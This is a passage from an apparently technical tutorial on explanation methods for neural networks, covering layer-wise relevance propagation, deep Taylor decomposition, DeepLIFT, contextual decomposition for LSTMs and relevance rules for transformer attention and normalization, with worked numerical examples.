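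The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, and a pixel with the value zero would get no score. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule measures each pixel from either the lowest or the highest value it could have, whichever would lower the neuron's value the most. A black pixel that feeds a neuron through a negative weight then gets a positive score, because a white pixel there would have lowered the neuron's value. This rule can therefore give relevance to a black cat, unlike gradient×input or integrated gradients with a black baseline.

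Sarpong and Commey report that combinations of rules are more faithful in experiments than any single rule. But the best combination depends on the network. Samek and colleagues found that the positive-weights rule gives maps that are not selective enough on a typical image classifier. They also cite tests in which it did better than a mixture of rules on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. They suggest the positive-weights rule as the default for an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameters to set.

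They also suggest searching for the rules and parameters that score best on an objective measure of explanation quality, if one exists for the task. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) treats this need to adjust and mix rules for each dataset as the main problem with LRP. Also, a measure used to choose the rules can no longer serve as an independent check of the resulting maps.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

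The first LRP rules were largely heuristic. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015, derives several of them from a standard approximation in calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes there. If the function is zero at the chosen point $\tilde x$, called a root point, the estimate consists entirely of one term per input:

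$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

Each term can serve as that input's score. For an image of a building, a good root point would be the same image with the building blurred away, so that the two images differ only in the building. Such an image is difficult to find for a deep network because the output is zero at many points, and most of them look nothing like a real image.

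Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. As long as the neuron is on, its ReLU is linear and the expansion has no error. Input $j$ then gets

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

and the choice of root point determines the rule.

For example, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ has a relevance of 12 and an activation of 2, so $c$ is 6. One way to reach a root is to reduce only the inputs with positive weights. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 1/3 brings the activation to zero, and the formula gives $x_1$ a score of 2/3 × 3 × 6 = 12 and $x_2$ a score of 0. This is the original form of the positive-weights rule, which leaves out the bias. The version in the table counts the bias as another input, so it gives $x_1$ only 9.

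Choosing the root nearest to the input, (0.4, 2.2), leads instead to the $w^2$ rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights and gives scores of 10.8 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for $x_2$. Here $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it reduced the unit's value, because the nearest point at which the unit switches off has a slightly higher $x_2$.

The basic rule corresponds to a root point at zero, but *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that zero is not a valid root in general. In the example, $h_1$ equals 1 when both inputs are zero, and this remainder becomes the bias's share. The epsilon and gamma rules use points closer to the actual activations, which Samek and colleagues offer as a reason these rules produce cleaner maps.

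The derivation is less secure in lower layers, because $c_k$ stands for everything above the neuron and may itself depend on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak enough to ignore, because summing over many neurons dilutes it. The proofs in the 2015 paper cover only networks with one hidden layer, an output that sums the hidden units, and zero or negative biases. For those networks, Montavon and colleagues show that the $w^2$ rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative score. The positive-weights and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules have the same guarantees within their intended input ranges.

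They tested the idea on a network of this kind with 400 hidden units, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the image border, which held no information, and the scores from an ordinary Taylor expansion around the nearest root added up to much less than the output. The deep Taylor scores added up to the output, as proved. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ maps were somewhat blurred but covered the digit well. They judged the maps by eye, although the task makes clear which digit should matter.

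Deep Taylor decomposition also does not derive the alpha-beta rule, except when $\beta$ is zero. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the rule for ReLU networks by treating the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the output to the inputs. The alpha-beta scores follow from how often the players visit each neuron at equilibrium, with suitable weighting. This gives the rule a precise interpretation but is not evidence that the scores are faithful.

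### The alarm and the link to gradient×input

The alarm can be written as a ReLU network, $y = 1 - h$ with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both detectors have gone off, $h$ is 0, so the basic rule gives all the relevance to the bias in $y$. None reaches $h$, so both inputs score 0.

The epsilon, gamma and positive-weights rules also give (0, 0), because each multiplies a weight by an activation and the activation here is zero. Some rules would give different scores if a different arrangement of ReLUs computed the same function.

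Gradient×input also gave (0, 0), because the two methods are equal under certain conditions. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, state that they are equal when the stabilizer $\epsilon$ goes to zero and every nonlinearity between the input and the logit is a ReLU. Max-pooling is also allowed, because both methods send everything to the largest value.

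The proof works backward from the output. Suppose the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k g_k$. A ReLU that is on has $a_k = z_k$, so these cancel in the basic rule:

$$R_j = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{on}} w_{jk}\, g_k = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

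A ReLU that is off adds nothing to either side, so the same relation holds one layer down, and so on to the input. In the small network, the derivatives at (1, 2) are 19 and −5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 19 and −10 again. Basic LRP therefore has the same saturation problem and noise as gradient×input on an ordinary ReLU network, and agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

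The equality fails for other activation functions because LRP passes relevance through them unchanged. This amounts to using the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, $a_k/z_k$, instead of the slope used in a gradient. For a single tanh unit with an input of 2, the output is 0.96, and LRP assigns all of it to the input. The slope there is only 0.07, so gradient×input gives 0.14. The ratio works badly for a sigmoid because the output is about 0.5 when the input is near zero, which makes the ratio very large. Without a stabilizer, contributions of 5 and −4.99 would get scores of roughly 251 and −251.

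The two methods also differ if $\epsilon$ is large enough to noticeably affect the result or if any layer uses the gamma or positive-weights rule. The proof also does not cover networks that multiply activations together, as LSTM gates and attention do, and these networks need additional rules.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains how the output differs from its value at a baseline. It runs the network on both the actual input and the baseline. Its Rescale rule then shares out relevance according to how much each contribution changed between the two runs. In the form that Poerner and colleagues use, with bars marking baseline values and the stabilizer left out, the rule is

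$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j - \bar a_j)\, w_{jk}}{z_k - \bar z_k}\, R_k$$

The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the subtraction and receive nothing.

At the baseline (0, 0), the alarm's hidden unit $h$ is 1 and the output is 0. At (1, 1), $h$ is 0 and the output is 1. The whole increase of 1 in the output comes from $h$, which falls by 1 and has a weight of −1. The value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, and each detector causes half of that fall, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

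DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also removes the jump in attribution that gradient×input, and therefore basic LRP, produces when a ReLU with a bias of −10 switches on. With a zero baseline and an input of 10.1, the rule attributes 0.1 to the input, which is the unit's whole output.

DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients for the alarm, including when one detector has a baseline of 0.5. The two methods can differ on deeper networks because integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along a path, while the Rescale rule takes an average slope for each neuron separately and multiplies these averages together. DeepLIFT needs only one extra forward pass, compared with dozens of forward and backward passes for integrated gradients, but it depends just as much on the choice of baseline.

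### LRP as an altered backward pass

Deep learning software computes gradients by automatic differentiation. During the forward pass it records each operation in a computation graph, and during the backward pass it multiplies the incoming gradient by each operation's derivative. LRP can use the same graph and backward pass but multiply by different factors.

A code example in *relevance propagation pytorch* (2021) does this for a linear layer in four steps. It computes the layer's outputs, divides each output's relevance by the output, runs the ordinary backward pass on these ratios, and multiplies the result by the layer's inputs. In the small network, the hidden values are 2 and 3 and their relevance scores are 12 and 3, so the ratios are 6 and 1. The backward pass multiplies these ratios by the weights and adds the products, which gives 19 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. Multiplying by the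 inputs of 1 and 2 gives scores of 19 and −10. For the gamma rule, the code would use the modified weights and bias instead.

Applying this to a whole network requires a rule for every kind of layer. Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, attaches rules to the network's modules, such as its linear or convolutional layers, and replaces the gradients passing through them with relevance. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) object in *Always Keep Your Promises* that new architectures keep introducing modules that each need their own rule. One extension of Zennit for transformers requires a modified copy of every model it supports.

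Lee and Millan Arias's alternative, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Most modules, even new ones, consist of the same few operations.

Automatic differentiation saves only the values it needs to compute gradients. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1 whatever the inputs, so the software does not store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that did save its values. It uses these to recompute the missing values, then calculates the postponed shares of relevance and sends them down the path it has already explored. Each operation passes on relevance at most once, and the running time grows with the size of the network at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass.

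The rule Lee and Millan Arias suggest for addition shares relevance by absolute value:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c$$

This avoids dividing by a small sum, but it gives negative terms relevance of the same sign as positive ones. For 3 + (−2), the negative term gets 40 per cent of the relevance, whereas the basic rule would give it −200 per cent.

Lee and Millan Arias checked their rules against the computation graphs of 15 models for images, text and sound, including GPT-2, Llama, the speech recognizer Whisper and Mamba, which processes sequences without attention. They report rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92 per cent. Their counts for the individual models add up to 30,865 operations, but this doesn't change the percentage. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were a variant of tensor splitting in Mamba and one was a weight normalization step in a speech model.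 This coverage doesn't measure how accurate the relevance scores are.

Lee and Millan Arias also compared DynamicLRP with Zennit on VGG16, an image classifier, by blurring the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another. A larger gap between the two curves is better, and DynamicLRP's gap was 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit. Its advantage came from identifying irrelevant pixels, since Zennit did slightly better when the most relevant pixels were blurred first. DynamicLRP was about a quarter slower and used 2.3 gigabytes of memory against Zennit's 1.4. Users also have to choose its parameters. For an image transformer, they set $\gamma$ to 130 in the convolutional layer, which is close to the positive-weights rule, and to 0.001 in the linear layers, which is almost the basic rule.

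## Recurrent networks: relevance propagation and contextual decomposition

The LRP rules for feed-forward networks divide relevance among the terms of a sum. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, so LRP needs an extra rule for dividing a product's relevance between the gate and the signal. Contextual decomposition (CD) avoids that choice by splitting both the gate and the signal into parts and multiplying the parts.

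### Sharing relevance between a gate and a signal

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares four rules for passing the relevance $R$ of a product $z_g z_s$ back to the gate $z_g$ and the signal $z_s$. The last column of the table applies each rule to an example with $z_g = 0.5$, $z_s = 0.8$ and $R = 0.4$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
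|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R$ | 0, 0.4 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R$ | 0.154, 0.246 |
| Absolute value | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | 0.154, 0.246 |
| Half each | $0.5R$ | $0.5R$ | 0.2, 0.2 |

The proportional and absolute-value rules agree here because both factors are positive. If the signal were −0.8, with a relevance of −0.4, the proportional rule would give 0.667 to the gate and −1.067 to the signal, while the absolute-value rule would give −0.154 and −0.246. The proportional shares grow without limit as the signal approaches −0.5, so Arras and colleagues add a stabilizer to the denominator. Both rules also split relevance by the relative sizes of the gate and the signal, which the network multiplies rather than adds. A fully open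 gate of 1 with a signal of 0.1 would get 91 per cent of the relevance, even though it only let the signal through unchanged.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined the size of the product. Suppose the old memory is 2 and the forget gate is 0.3, so the old memory contributes 0.6 to the new one. The current step adds 0.4, for a total of 1. If the new memory has a relevance of 1, then 0.6 goes back to the old memory and 0.4 to the new signal. With a forget gate of 0.9, the old memory would contribute 1.8 out of 2.2 and get 82 per cent of the relevance. The gate therefore still controls how much relevance reaches earlier words.

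*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) derives this rule from deep Taylor decomposition and reports that the method doesn't yield the absolute-value or half-each rules. One way to see why is to look for the nearest root, the closest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate can get close to zero but never reaches it, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero. Moving to that point changes only the signal, so the signal gets all the relevance. The argument depends on the standard LSTM's activation functions, because a signal that also came from a sigmoid couldn't reach zero either.

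*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that giving all the relevance at a product to the signal is the same as computing gradient×input with the gate held constant. Ordinary gradient×input would give the full 0.4 to the signal and another 0.4 to the gate, so the total would double at every product. For this reason, Arras and colleagues discount the recurrent-network results of Ancona and colleagues, who tested LRP with ordinary gradients at the products.

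Halving both of those scores gives the half-each rule, which *MambaLRP* (2024) uses for the multiplicative gates in Mamba. Mamba also computes some of its memory coefficients from the current input. For these, *MambaLRP* follows the all-to-signal rule and passes relevance only to the memory and the input that the coefficients multiply.

The rest of the backward pass uses the feed-forward rules, and the epsilon rule divides relevance between the current word and the previous hidden state. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of its embedding's entries. A variant in the 2017 paper splits the relevance assigned to each neuron's bias equally among the neuron's inputs, so total relevance stays the same.

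The all-to-signal rule gives no relevance to a word that affects the output only by opening or closing gates, however much the output depends on it. Even so, in arithmetic tests this rule recovered the right inputs far better than the other three rules. *Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (2019) applies LRP outside language, to an LSTM that predicts financial returns, and divides each predicted return among the input factors much as a linear model would.

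### Following the memory forward

Forward methods for LSTMs start from the cell state, because the LSTM updates it by addition. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, first scored word $j$ by the change in memory when the LSTM read it:

$$s_j = W\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big)$$

Here $W$ holds the output weights for the target class, $o_T$ is the final output gate and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The differences telescope, so the scores add up to the logit. But they don't account for later forget gates. Suppose the first word writes 1 into an empty memory cell. At the second word, the forget gate multiplies this by 0.1 and the word adds 0.5, so the memory goes from 1 to 0.6. If the output gate and weight are both 1, the first word scores $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and the second scores $\tanh(0.6) - \tanh(1) = -0.225$,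 even though the first word contributes only 0.1 of the final 0.6.

Murdoch and Szlam's second version, the cell decomposition, follows each contribution to the end:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_j\, g_j$$

In the example, the first word's contribution to the final memory is 0.1 and the second word's is 0.5. Adding them in order and taking differences of tanh gives scores of 0.100 and 0.437. The total is still 0.537, but most of it now goes to the second word.

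They tested both versions on WikiMovies, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about films with matching Wikipedia articles. They used the scores to extract phrases, such as "written by" followed by a name, and then answered questions by looking for these phrases. They answered 74.3 per cent of the test questions correctly with the cell decomposition, 69.4 per cent with the first version and 57.4 per cent with gradient scores. The LSTM itself got 80.1 per cent. For questions about a film's genre, the three methods got 65, 42 and 21 per cent, but there was almost no difference between them when the question gave the director and asked for the film. The scores clearly find useful phrases, but a phrase can be a reliable clue to the answer without being the one the LSTM used.

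The cell decomposition attributes $i_j$ and $g_j$ to word $j$ alone, although both also depend on the previous hidden state and therefore on earlier words. So it can't separate what "good" contributes in "not good" from how "not" changes that contribution.

### How contextual decomposition works

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced CD to make this separation. The user chooses a phrase, which may be a single word, and the method writes every state of the LSTM as a sum of two vectors:

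$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ vectors hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ vectors hold everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. All four start at zero, and CD updates them at each step as it processes the sequence from left to right.

A gate applies a sigmoid to a sum, and the signal applies a tanh to a sum, so CD first has to turn each result into separate contributions. Murdoch and colleagues call this linearization. It gives each term inside the function its Shapley value, the average change it makes over all orders of adding the terms. For two terms, the contribution of the first is

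$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

For inputs of 2 and −1, the function's value is $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. Adding the 2 first raises the result from 0 to 0.964, while adding it second raises the result from −0.762 to 0.762, a change of 1.523. Its contribution is the average of these two changes, 1.244. The contribution of the −1 is −0.482, and the two contributions add up to 0.762. The contribution of the 2 is larger than any value the function can output, because tanh never exceeds 1.

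There are at most four terms (the current word, the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias), so at most 24 orders need averaging. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they allowed only orders that begin with the bias.

CD next multiplies the gate by the signal and sorts the products. Suppose the input gate of 0.5 consists of 0.1 from the phrase, 0.1 from other words and 0.3 from the bias, and the signal of 0.8 consists of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 from the same sources. The table shows all nine products, with those that count toward $\beta$ in bold.

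| Gate part | Signal from phrase (0.6) | Signal from others (0.3) | Signal from bias (−0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase (0.1) | **0.06** | 0.03 | **−0.01** |
| Others (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Bias (0.3) | **0.18** | 0.09 | −0.03 |

Of the 0.4 that the LSTM writes into memory, 0.23 goes to the phrase. This is the sum of the products of the phrase's own parts with each other or with a bias. The remaining 0.17 goes to $\gamma$, including every product that involves another word and the product of the two biases.

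CD treats the forget gate the same way. If the phrase's share of the old memory is 1 and the forget gate is 0.9, with 0.3 of that coming from later words, then 0.6 stays with the phrase and 0.3 moves to $\gamma$. CD then splits the tanh of the new memory into two contributions and multiplies both by the output gate. At the end of the sequence, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score, in the same units as a logit.

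CD removes other words' direct contributions from the $\beta$ part, but those words still affect its size. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate because doing so did not improve their results, so other words can still scale the phrase's contribution through that gate. Linearization also makes the phrase's contribution depend on other words. In the tanh example, the input of 2 would contribute 0.964 if the other input were 0, but only 0.50 if the other input were also 2.

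### Word scores, phrase scores and interactions

LRP works backward from one chosen output and scores every word in a single backward pass. CD works forward from one chosen phrase, so it needs a full pass for each word it scores separately. Scoring every word in a 20-word sequence takes about 400 steps with CD and 40 with LRP, including LRP's forward pass. CD has an advantage when there are many outputs, because one pass scores the chosen phrase for every word in a language model's vocabulary, while LRP needs a new backward pass for each output.

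Arras and colleagues' 2019 overview lists the prediction as the quantity that both LRP and contextual decomposition (CD) redistribute. LRP's word scores add up to the prediction, apart from what the biases and the stabilizer absorb. In CD, the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ parts for any one phrase add up to the logit, apart from the output layer's bias. CD scores computed separately for each word generally do not add up to the logit, because an interaction between two words is assigned to $\gamma$ when either word is scored and is therefore left out of both scores.

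For example, suppose one word fully determines a gate value of 0.5 and another fully determines a signal value of 0.8. CD scores each word alone as 0, because the product always involves the other word, and scores the two together as 0.4. LRP's all-to-signal rule gives 0 to the gate word and 0.4 to the signal word, while the half-each rule gives 0.2 to each. The LRP scores also add up to 0.4 under either rule, but they don't show that the 0.4 exists only because the words occur together.

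CD can measure this interaction by subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

$$I(A, B) = \mathrm{CD}(A \cup B) - \mathrm{CD}(A) - \mathrm{CD}(B)$$

In the example, the interaction is 0.4. Murdoch and colleagues calculated interactions for negations in a film-review classifier, with the negating word as $A$ and the phrase it negates as $B$. The scores clearly separated positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting". Occlusion was the only other method in their comparison that can produce interaction scores, and its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped noticeably around zero. People labelled the phrases, so the test measures whether the interactions have the sign a reader would expect.

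LRP's word scores take less computation and are suited to locating evidence, while CD is better for testing whether two pieces of evidence work together. The two methods did about equally well when researchers deleted the words ranked most relevant, but CD failed on an arithmetic task that LRP handled well with its all-to-signal rule.

### Extending CD to images

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to convolutional networks. The chosen group is now a patch of pixels instead of a phrase. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by the weights separately and divides the bias between them in proportion to the absolute sizes of the results. Max-pooling picks the position with the largest total and keeps both parts from that position. For a ReLU, the rule is

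$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

Singh and colleagues had first used the averaging method from LSTMs, but it worked poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It gave unrealistically large scores to some parts of the image that should not have mattered. The new ReLU rule largely stopped this, and dividing the bias reduced the noise in the maps, though they judged both improvements by eye. Neither change made much difference on smaller models.

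The new rule treats the two parts differently. Suppose a ReLU gets 3 from the patch and −2 from the rest of the image, so its output is 1. The averaging method assigns 2 to the patch and −1 to the rest, while the new rule assigns 3 and −2. If the user chooses the rest of the image as the group instead, it scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$. The scores that the patch and its surroundings each get as the chosen group therefore add up to 3 instead of 1.

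An image has too many possible patches to score them all, so Singh and colleagues' agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) builds a hierarchy. It first scores small pieces of the image, selects the highest-scoring ones, and considers adding each neighbouring piece. It ranks these additions by how much they raise the group's CD score, then repeats the process until the groups have merged. For text, it starts with single words and adds adjacent ones.

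In a hockey photograph that a network correctly classified as "puck", ACD found separate patches for the puck and the player's skates. The score for "puck" stood out from the scores for other likely classes only after the patches merged. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat skates as supporting evidence for a puck. A map of single pixels could highlight both objects, but it would not show that the prediction depended on their combination.

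Singh and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an image that made the network misclassify it changed the hierarchy. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the orders in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after the change was 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the attack. With occlusion scores in place of CD, it was 0.13 to 0.26. They take this as a sign that ACD captures fundamental features and ignores noise. However, the network's prediction did change, so an explanation that stays nearly the same may miss the cause.

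### Choosing which interactions count

CD's sorting rule can discard information that matters. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between help the network predict when the verb will come. If those words open a gate that releases the information about "boys", the original CD assigns that information to $\gamma$.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, therefore let the user decide which products belong to the phrase, and call the result generalized CD. Their main version also counts products of a signal from the phrase and a gate part from other words toward the phrase, following the reasoning behind LRP's all-to-signal rule. It adds the product of the two biases too, but only at steps within the phrase. At such a step, these changes would raise the phrase's share in the table from 0.23 to 0.26. Jumelet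 et al. also split the output gate and average over all orders instead of putting the bias first.

Jumelet and colleagues used the method on a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text, starting with subject-verb agreement. Each sentence had a subject and a second noun before the verb, and each noun could be singular or plural. They compared the full model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, then repeated the comparison using only selected parts of the decomposition. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher.

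| Subject, second noun | Full model | Subject | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The "biases only" column excludes direct contributions from the words, although the words can still affect the gates. It favours a singular verb in nearly every sentence, whether the subject is singular or plural. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model predicts a singular verb by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural one. This default does not reflect the training text, where the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones.

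The last column is more sensitive to how the method averages. When Jumelet and colleagues put the bias first in every order, as in the original CD, the figures for singular subjects fell from 72.7 and 60.5 per cent to 14.8 and 14.3, which would seem to mean that singular nouns favour plural verbs most of the time. The "biases only" results hardly changed, so the evidence for a singular default is stronger than the evidence for any claim about what singular nouns contribute on their own. Jumelet and colleagues describe the link between plural subjects and verbs as causal, but they calculated these scores by selecting terms in a decomposition and did not test whether changing the network's input or activations changed its choice of verb.

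Jumelet and colleagues also studied sentences like "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". Either "he" or "she" could reasonably follow "because", so the model's prediction alone doesn't show whether it connects the pronoun with the right noun. They built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns. Male nouns contributed more to "he" and female nouns more to "she". But the biases favoured "he", and even in sentences with two female nouns, the subject's score favoured "he" 77.2 per cent of the time. This fell to 0.8 per cent when they left out the output layer's bias, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she".

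In a second set of sentences, the nouns were occupations with a male or female stereotype, such as doctor and nurse. The full model preferred "he" in 84.6 per cent of the sentences where both occupations were stereotypically female. Leaving out the output bias reversed the preference in the nouns' own scores for clearly female nouns, but not for these occupations. In this case the default was also the more common form, since "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues found similar results with another LSTM, but say that explaining where such defaults come from would require a wider range of models.

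### Measuring interaction as a network learns

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned CD's interactions into a measure of how much two groups of words depend on each other. They call it decompositional interdependence:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

Here $h_A$ is the $\beta$ part of the hidden state when $A$ is the chosen phrase. The measure is 0 if the two groups contribute independently, and dividing by the size of the joint contribution makes different cases easier to compare.

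In English sentences, interdependence was highest between words close together. Among pairs the same number of words apart, it was generally higher when the words were more closely connected grammatically. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" depends directly on "questions" but is four grammatical links from "the". The pattern held for content words and function words, and was clearer for pairs further apart.

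Saphra and Lopez then used artificial data to study how an LSTM learns a long-distance rule such as "either" predicting "or". They generated a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 sequences, each with an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol. In one version, the spans also appeared many times elsewhere in the data, so the network could memorize them. In the other, they appeared only between the opening and closing symbols.

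Networks trained with familiar spans predicted the closing symbol poorly when the test contained new spans, as if they had never learned the rule. But when Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, they found that these networks had learned the connection sooner than the others. The opening symbol was also much more interdependent with the span in these networks, and this interdependence grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs build long-distance relations on top of shorter sequences they already know, which speeds up learning but makes the result depend on those sequences. They note that faster learning could also have a simpler cause, because familiar spans produce smaller errors that interfere less with the training signal for the rule, so the evidence from interdependence is important to their argument.

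That evidence depends on CD dividing credit correctly between a phrase and its interactions. Saphra and Lopez checked that the two parts of the decomposition add up to the network's logits, and found an average relative error below 0.00001. But they acknowledge that this check can't detect credit assigned to the wrong part, since moving credit from one part to the other leaves the sum unchanged.

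## Transformers: relevance rules and forward decomposition

A transformer multiplies attention weights by values, much as an LSTM multiplies gates by signals, and it also divides each vector by a measure of its size. Gradient×input assigns relevance incorrectly at both steps. Some methods correct this by changing the backward pass at these steps, while others split the activations during the forward pass, as contextual decomposition (CD) does in LSTMs.

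### What goes wrong in normalization and attention

A vector with entries 3 and 4 has length 5, so dividing by the length gives $y_1 = 0.6$ and $y_2 = 0.8$. If the target output is $f = 2y_1 + y_2$, its value is 2. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to the original entries are 0.16 and −0.12, and multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives scores of 0.48 and −0.48. The scores add up to zero, although the output is 2.

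This happens for any vector and any target. The sum of the gradient×input scores measures how fast the output changes when all the entries grow in proportion, and a normalized vector does not change at all when its input grows in proportion. (LayerNorm, the original form of normalization in transformers, also subtracts the mean. With two different entries it would always return 1 and −1, in one order or the other, so the example leaves the subtraction out.)

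Real networks add a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show how much of the total score then survives LayerNorm:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, normalization leaves one part in 100,000 of the total gradient×input score. Most current language models normalize the last vector just before they compute the logits, so the gradient×input scores of that vector's entries sum to nearly zero, however large the logit is.

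Attention has the opposite fault. The model derives a query from the position it is updating and a key from each position it can draw on. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, is an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. If two tokens have scores of 1.1 and 0, the exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 0, the head's output is about 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

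All of this output comes from one product, 0.75 × 4, which gradient×input counts twice, as it does at an LSTM's gates. The value and the weight each get 3. The softmax passes only 0.82 of the weight's share to the first attention score. That score is itself the product of a query and a key, which each get the full 0.82. The total is therefore 3 + 0.82 + 0.82, or about 4.65, although the output is only 3. Ali and colleagues prove that the excess is twice the covariance between attention scores and values, weighted by attention. The excess is negative if the positions with high attention scores hold low values.

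The sum of the gradient×input scores followed the output poorly in a transformer trained to classify film reviews. In another, trained to classify handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches, the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

### Freezing the weights and the scale

Early versions of LRP for transformers tried to propagate relevance through every operation. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses a first-order Taylor expansion for softmax and normalization and divides the constant term equally among the inputs. This conserves total relevance, but an input can receive relevance just for being present. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), such rules can become numerically unstable at the softmax and do not conserve relevance when attention weights multiply values.

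The repair that Ali and colleagues proposed is simpler. They treat the attention weights, and the factor by which normalization rescales a vector, as constants during the backward pass. Other researchers often call the result CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Each attention head becomes a linear layer whose weights happen to be the attention weights $p_{ij}$, and the basic LRP rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

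In the attention example, the first token's value gets the whole 3, and the query and keys get nothing. This is the all-to-signal rule from LSTMs with the attention weight as the gate. In the normalization example, $f$ becomes $(2x_1 + x_2)/5$, and the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2.

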